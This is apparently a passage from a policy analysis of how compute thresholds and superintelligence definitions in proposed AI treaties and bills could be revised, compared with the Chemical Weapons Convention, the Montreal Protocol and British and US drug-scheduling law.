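
### How the definitions age

A compute limit becomes outdated fastest, because developers can build more capable models with the same amount of compute every year. A list of dangerous abilities becomes outdated when models acquire one that isn't on it. A threshold based on outperforming humans can rise without any change in its wording, because people perform better with better software.

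The British definition partly adjusts itself because it depends on whether a system could overcome the authorities. If the police and armed forces improve their defences, a system that could have beaten them in 2026 may be unable to in 2030 and would then no longer count as superintelligence. The reverse could happen if the government neglected its defences.

Doing nothing is therefore a choice. A government that wants a looser compute limit can get one by blocking every change.

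### The two draft agreements between states

The If Anyone Builds It draft would create an international agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The agency's Director-General would propose changes to the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the limit worldwide.

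If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could make the change at once, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft doesn't restrict this power to tightening the limits, although few emergencies seem likely to call for larger training runs.

The council needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to exempt a particular activity, such as training a medical model above 10^24 FLOP, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everybody. Eight members who couldn't get an exemption for one hospital could instead vote to let every developer train at that scale. This is probably unintended, and requiring two-thirds for any increase would fix it.

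MIRI's later agreement starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's updates. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to a change. Fewer parties do make negotiation simpler, but two rivals can deadlock as completely as fifteen. The formal rules make the limits as easy to raise as to lower, but in practice a veto favours loosening, because the old limit stays in force while better algorithms allow more capable systems to be built within it.

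### National and European powers

ControlAI's bill makes restrictions easier to tighten than to loosen in several places. The Home Secretary could add a skill or a line of research if both Houses of Parliament approved it. Regulations adding a resource other than computing power would need no vote and would stand unless either House rejected them. But ministers "must" list the four original skills and automated AI research, so removing any of those would require a new Act. The Home Secretary could also put a computing supplier on the register by sending it a notice with reasons, but would need Parliament's approval to remove it.

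The six-monthly review covers only the minister's published assessment of the precautions that developers must take. The minister does not have to consider every six months whether the four skills are still the right ones. A separate yearly report on international risks must discuss newly emerging lines of research, which would at least raise that question.

S. 2938, as published by the U.S. Congress, would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of an "advanced" AI system to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations. The new definition would take effect only if a joint resolution became law, which normally requires both chambers and the President's signature and is about as hard as passing a new bill. The testing programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. If training efficiency tripled every year and Congress never changed the definition, a developer at the end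 of the seven years could stay outside the programme with a model that would take about 2 × 10^29 operations to train today.

The Sanders-Casar bill gives more power to officials. Its new department would make the safety rules, Roll Call reported, and the department's head would adjust the pause's compute figure every year. In a press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, Sanders promised rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country". But the scientists on the board that Sanders and Casar describe would only give advice, which the department's head could ignore. Landes points out that reversing the permanent ban would take another Act of Congress, because the ban is in the statute itself.

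The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that changes details of a law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have three months to object and could extend that period by another three. The Commission had not used this power when the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

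The Commission can also apply the systemic-risk duties to a particular model, whatever its training compute, after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The small, efficient model could therefore come under the duties without any change to the 10^25 threshold. This works because the consequence is extra regulation. It would be much harder to defend if the designation made lawful work a crime.

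| Text | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Is tightening easier than loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Director-General | Majority of a 15-member council | Slightly, through the emergency power |
| MIRI's agreement | Technical body | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | No |
| British bill | Home Secretary | Parliament, by a vote or by not objecting | Yes |
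| S. 2938 | Energy Secretary | Congress and the President | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill (pause figure) | Head of the new department | Head of the new department | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | No |

### How the chemical treaty changes its lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending its main text and a faster one for its schedules. An amendment to the main text, which contains the definition of a chemical weapon, takes effect only if no country votes against it at the amendment conference and every country that voted for it then ratifies it.

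Article XV allows any member state to propose a change to the schedules through a simplified procedure. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to assess the consequences, and the 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no country objects in the next 90 days, it is approved. It binds every member state 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, including those that did not respond. The whole process takes about 360 days.

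A single objection sends a proposal to the next yearly conference of all the members. They try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can decide by a two-thirds majority.

The Novichok listing took this longer route. In October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of the agents. Russia made a rival proposal that included another Novichok and a different group of nerve agents. The council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected shortly before the 90 days ran out. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, after Russia dropped the part of its proposal that the others would not accept. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 600 days after the first proposal.

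The delay was tolerable because using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. A training run just below a compute limit, by contrast, is lawful until the limit is lowered, unless another part of the ban applies.

The treaty also has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and advise the Director-General. They can't propose or vote on changes, and they depend on what governments will tell them. In a report for the treaty's 2013 review, the board noted a former Soviet scientist's published claims about Novichok nerve agents but said it had insufficient information to comment on whether the agents existed, although several governments knew they did.

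### Binding votes under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, gives a majority more power to bind a minority than the chemical treaty does. Scientific and technical panels review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then "adjust" how much and how soon countries must cut chemicals already on the treaty's lists. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally binds all parties six months after the official notice, without ratification.

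The parties have used this power to tighten the rules quickly. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996. In practice the parties have agreed by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably made it harder for one country to hold out.

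Adding a new chemical, by contrast, takes a formal amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in October 2016 to add HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

A treaty on AI could divide its powers in the same way, letting parties change a compute limit by vote but requiring ratification to restrict a new field of research. The ozone negotiators had an advantage, though, because chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and could make money from a phase-out, whereas nobody has a substitute for training compute to sell.

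### Whether revision can keep pace

If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3). A compute limit has to halve just as often to keep the same abilities out of reach. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the limit has to halve every 3.6 months. The table shows how much efficiency would improve between a proposal and the day it took effect.

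| Procedure | Time | Gain at threefold a year | Gain at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change by a Director-General | None | None | None |
| EU delegated act, objection period only | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Chemical schedules, nobody objects | 360 days | 3 times | 10 times |
| Montreal adjustment, shortest notice | About 1 year | 3 times | 10 times |
| Novichok listing | 600 days | 6 times | 44 times |
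| Montreal amendment on HFCs, from adoption | 808 days | 11 times | 164 times |

A body using the chemical procedure could still keep up by setting limits low enough to allow for future efficiency gains. Suppose it measures efficiency once a year and each new limit takes a year to come into force. By the time a limit is replaced, the evidence behind it is two years old, and efficiency has improved ninefold. The body would therefore have to set each limit at a ninth of the figure its evidence supports. If the evidence supported 10^24 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^23. Because the procedure is slow, the limit would have to be low enough to block some harmless projects too.

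Setting the limit in anticipation of progress works when progress is steady but fails when it is sudden. The efficiency paper cuts the necessary compute tenfold on the day it appears. If the limit stayed at 10^24 for the 360 days of the chemical procedure, a company with 1,000 H100s could complete 12 successive training runs of that size, each equivalent to a run with ten times as much compute before the paper. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors could refuse to approve those runs in the meantime. The power to withhold approval may matter more than the power to amend the limit, because it takes effect the same day.

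### Limits that tighten by themselves

A law could avoid the delay by including a formula. A limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of three a year would reach 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, with no further vote. Each step in the Montreal Protocol's timetables similarly takes effect on a date agreed beforehand.

The advantage is that the rule no longer loosens when the parties deadlock. Anyone who wants the limit to stay where it is has to persuade the others, and that seems the right place for the burden if the takeover premise is correct. Developers also know years ahead what they will be allowed to do.

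Nobody knows the right factor to put in the formula. If it assumes threefold a year and the true rate is sixfold, the most capable legal model after three years is equivalent to one trained with eight times the original limit. If the true rate is only 1.57, the lowest of the earlier estimates, the limit is seven times stricter than it needs to be. The formula could also lose credibility. At threefold a year, the banned range would begin at 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years, where MIRI's agreement now only starts to require approval. The law would then forbid quite ordinary models because of a guess made when it was drafted.

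One compromise is to let the formula set the limit unless the revising body votes to correct it. The body would still need good measurements, but a deadlock would not pose the same danger as it does under a fixed limit.

### Vetoes and vacancies

Neither the United States nor China is likely to join a treaty that lets other countries shrink its largest industries without its consent. This is a strong practical argument for giving both a veto, since a ban would fail if either stayed out. But each would be tempted to block a tighter limit whenever its own companies were ahead, or to trade its consent for something unrelated.

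Reversing the default would reduce the harm. A temporary tightening could stay in force until both governments agreed to lift it. World Trade Organization members follow a similar rule in trade disputes, adopting rulings automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to.

The WTO also shows how a determined government can get round such a rule. The United States could not veto rulings, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges instead. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, and losing countries have since been able to stall rulings by appealing to a body that cannot meet. The If Anyone Builds It draft has the same weakness. Appointing a Director-General takes two-thirds of the council, so six members could leave the post empty, and then nobody could use the emergency power. It would help if the previous Director-General or a deputy served until the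 council agreed on a successor.

### Capture by companies or governments

The people best able to judge where the line belongs mostly work for the companies it restricts. A company might press for a higher limit so that it could train bigger models. It might also welcome a lower limit that applied only to new models, which would keep rivals from catching up. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove the conflict of interest, but also much of the expertise.

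Where people work is an imperfect guide to their opinions, though. The Los Angeles Times reported that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Disclosure rules and a ban on advisers holding shares would exclude fewer useful people than a ban on anyone who has worked in the industry.

Governments can capture a body too, by withholding evidence from it or ignoring its advice. In Britain, ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before adding a substance to the list of controlled drugs, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2023 the council recommended against listing nitrous oxide, and the government listed it anyway. Ministers may have had good reasons, since they answer to voters and the council doesn't. But a board that can only advise, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, protects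 the public only when a minister is badly informed and willing to listen. Publishing the advice and requiring the minister to reply in writing would at least show voters whether the minister had misunderstood the evidence or knowingly rejected the advice.

### Making crimes by regulation

When the Home Secretary adds a line of research to the British bill's list, intentionally pursuing it becomes a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Supporters can point out that drug law already works this way. Ministers add drugs to the controlled list with Parliament's approval, and supplying a drug in the most serious class can also bring a life sentence. Legislators can't pass a new Act each time a chemist alters a molecule, and they will have even less time to keep up with AI.

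The objection is that approval by Parliament is a weak check. Members can accept or reject regulations but almost never amend them, debates are short, and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979. The bill also provides no transition period. A laboratory partway through a lawful project would have to stop on the day the regulations took effect, because each day it continued would be a new offence. The chemical treaty's 180 days give companies time to adjust, but a notice period that long would defeat the ban's purpose if the research was dangerous.

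British drug law offers a middle course. Since 2011 ministers have been able to control a new drug immediately, for up to a year, as long as Parliament approves the order within 40 sitting days. Making or supplying the drug becomes a crime, but simply possessing it doesn't. An AI law could begin with an order to stop work, backed by modest penalties, and reserve life sentences for activities that Parliament had fully debated. The bill's emergency directions already provide most of what such an order would need.

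American courts have accepted something similar. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld officials' power to temporarily list a new drug as a controlled substance, which made manufacturing it a crime. The justices noted that Congress had limited the power to cases of "imminent hazard to the public safety". They did not decide whether Congress must give officials more precise guidance for rules that create crimes than for ordinary regulation. A law that let a department redefine superintelligence without such guidance would invite a legal challenge. A power to adjust a compute figure each year for a stated reason would be much easier to defend.

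Giving this power to an international body is harder still. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision that the Montreal Protocol's parties had made after the United States ratified the treaty. The judges treated the decision as a political commitment and said reading it as binding domestic law would raise serious constitutional problems. If MIRI's technical body lowered its limit, American prosecutors would probably need a domestic law or regulation with the new figure before they could charge anyone under it. Britain would need one too, because treaties don't change British law by themselves. This extra step would lengthen every delay in the timing table.

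Under EU law, the Commission may change only the "non-essential" parts of a law by delegated act, a limit that other drafters could copy. A threshold that triggers safety tests can count as non-essential, but the definition of a crime punishable by life in prison can't.

### Evidence for moving a limit

To lower a compute limit sensibly, a body has to know how much less compute developers now need for the same ability. It could choose a few existing models and find out each year how little compute it takes to match them. The training runs that developers have to declare would supply much of this information. The compute needed for new abilities may not fall at the same pace as the compute needed to match existing models. The estimate would also miss methods that companies kept secret or that worked only above the limit.

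A body with the power to redraw the line would also need test results from examiners whom developers couldn't mislead. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's code, training data and weights, and would have testers try to break its safeguards as skilled criminals would. The British bill would let inspectors test a system without its developer watching and forbid the developer to keep the detailed results, which should stop companies from training models to pass the tests.

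This secrecy conflicts with another part of the British bill, which requires ministers to justify their rules on precautions to Parliament. Ministers may disclose only general conclusions from the inspectors' tests, so members of Parliament could approve a new crime based on results they were not allowed to see. A small committee with security clearance could examine the details, as the Intelligence and Security Committee already does for the intelligence services.

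Raising a limit takes different evidence, which a successful ban makes scarce. If nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, researchers can't learn whether such a model built with the latest methods would be safe. They could still study the larger models that existed before the ban, and a monitored laboratory could be allowed a few runs slightly above the limit. Researchers would have to predict how each new model would behave before testing it, and show that their predictions stayed accurate as the models grew. Even a long record of success would be weaker evidence for a large increase than for a small one. The body would also need records of what the limit had prevented, such as the medical projects it had turned away, because people harmed by an overly strict limit may never know what they have lost.
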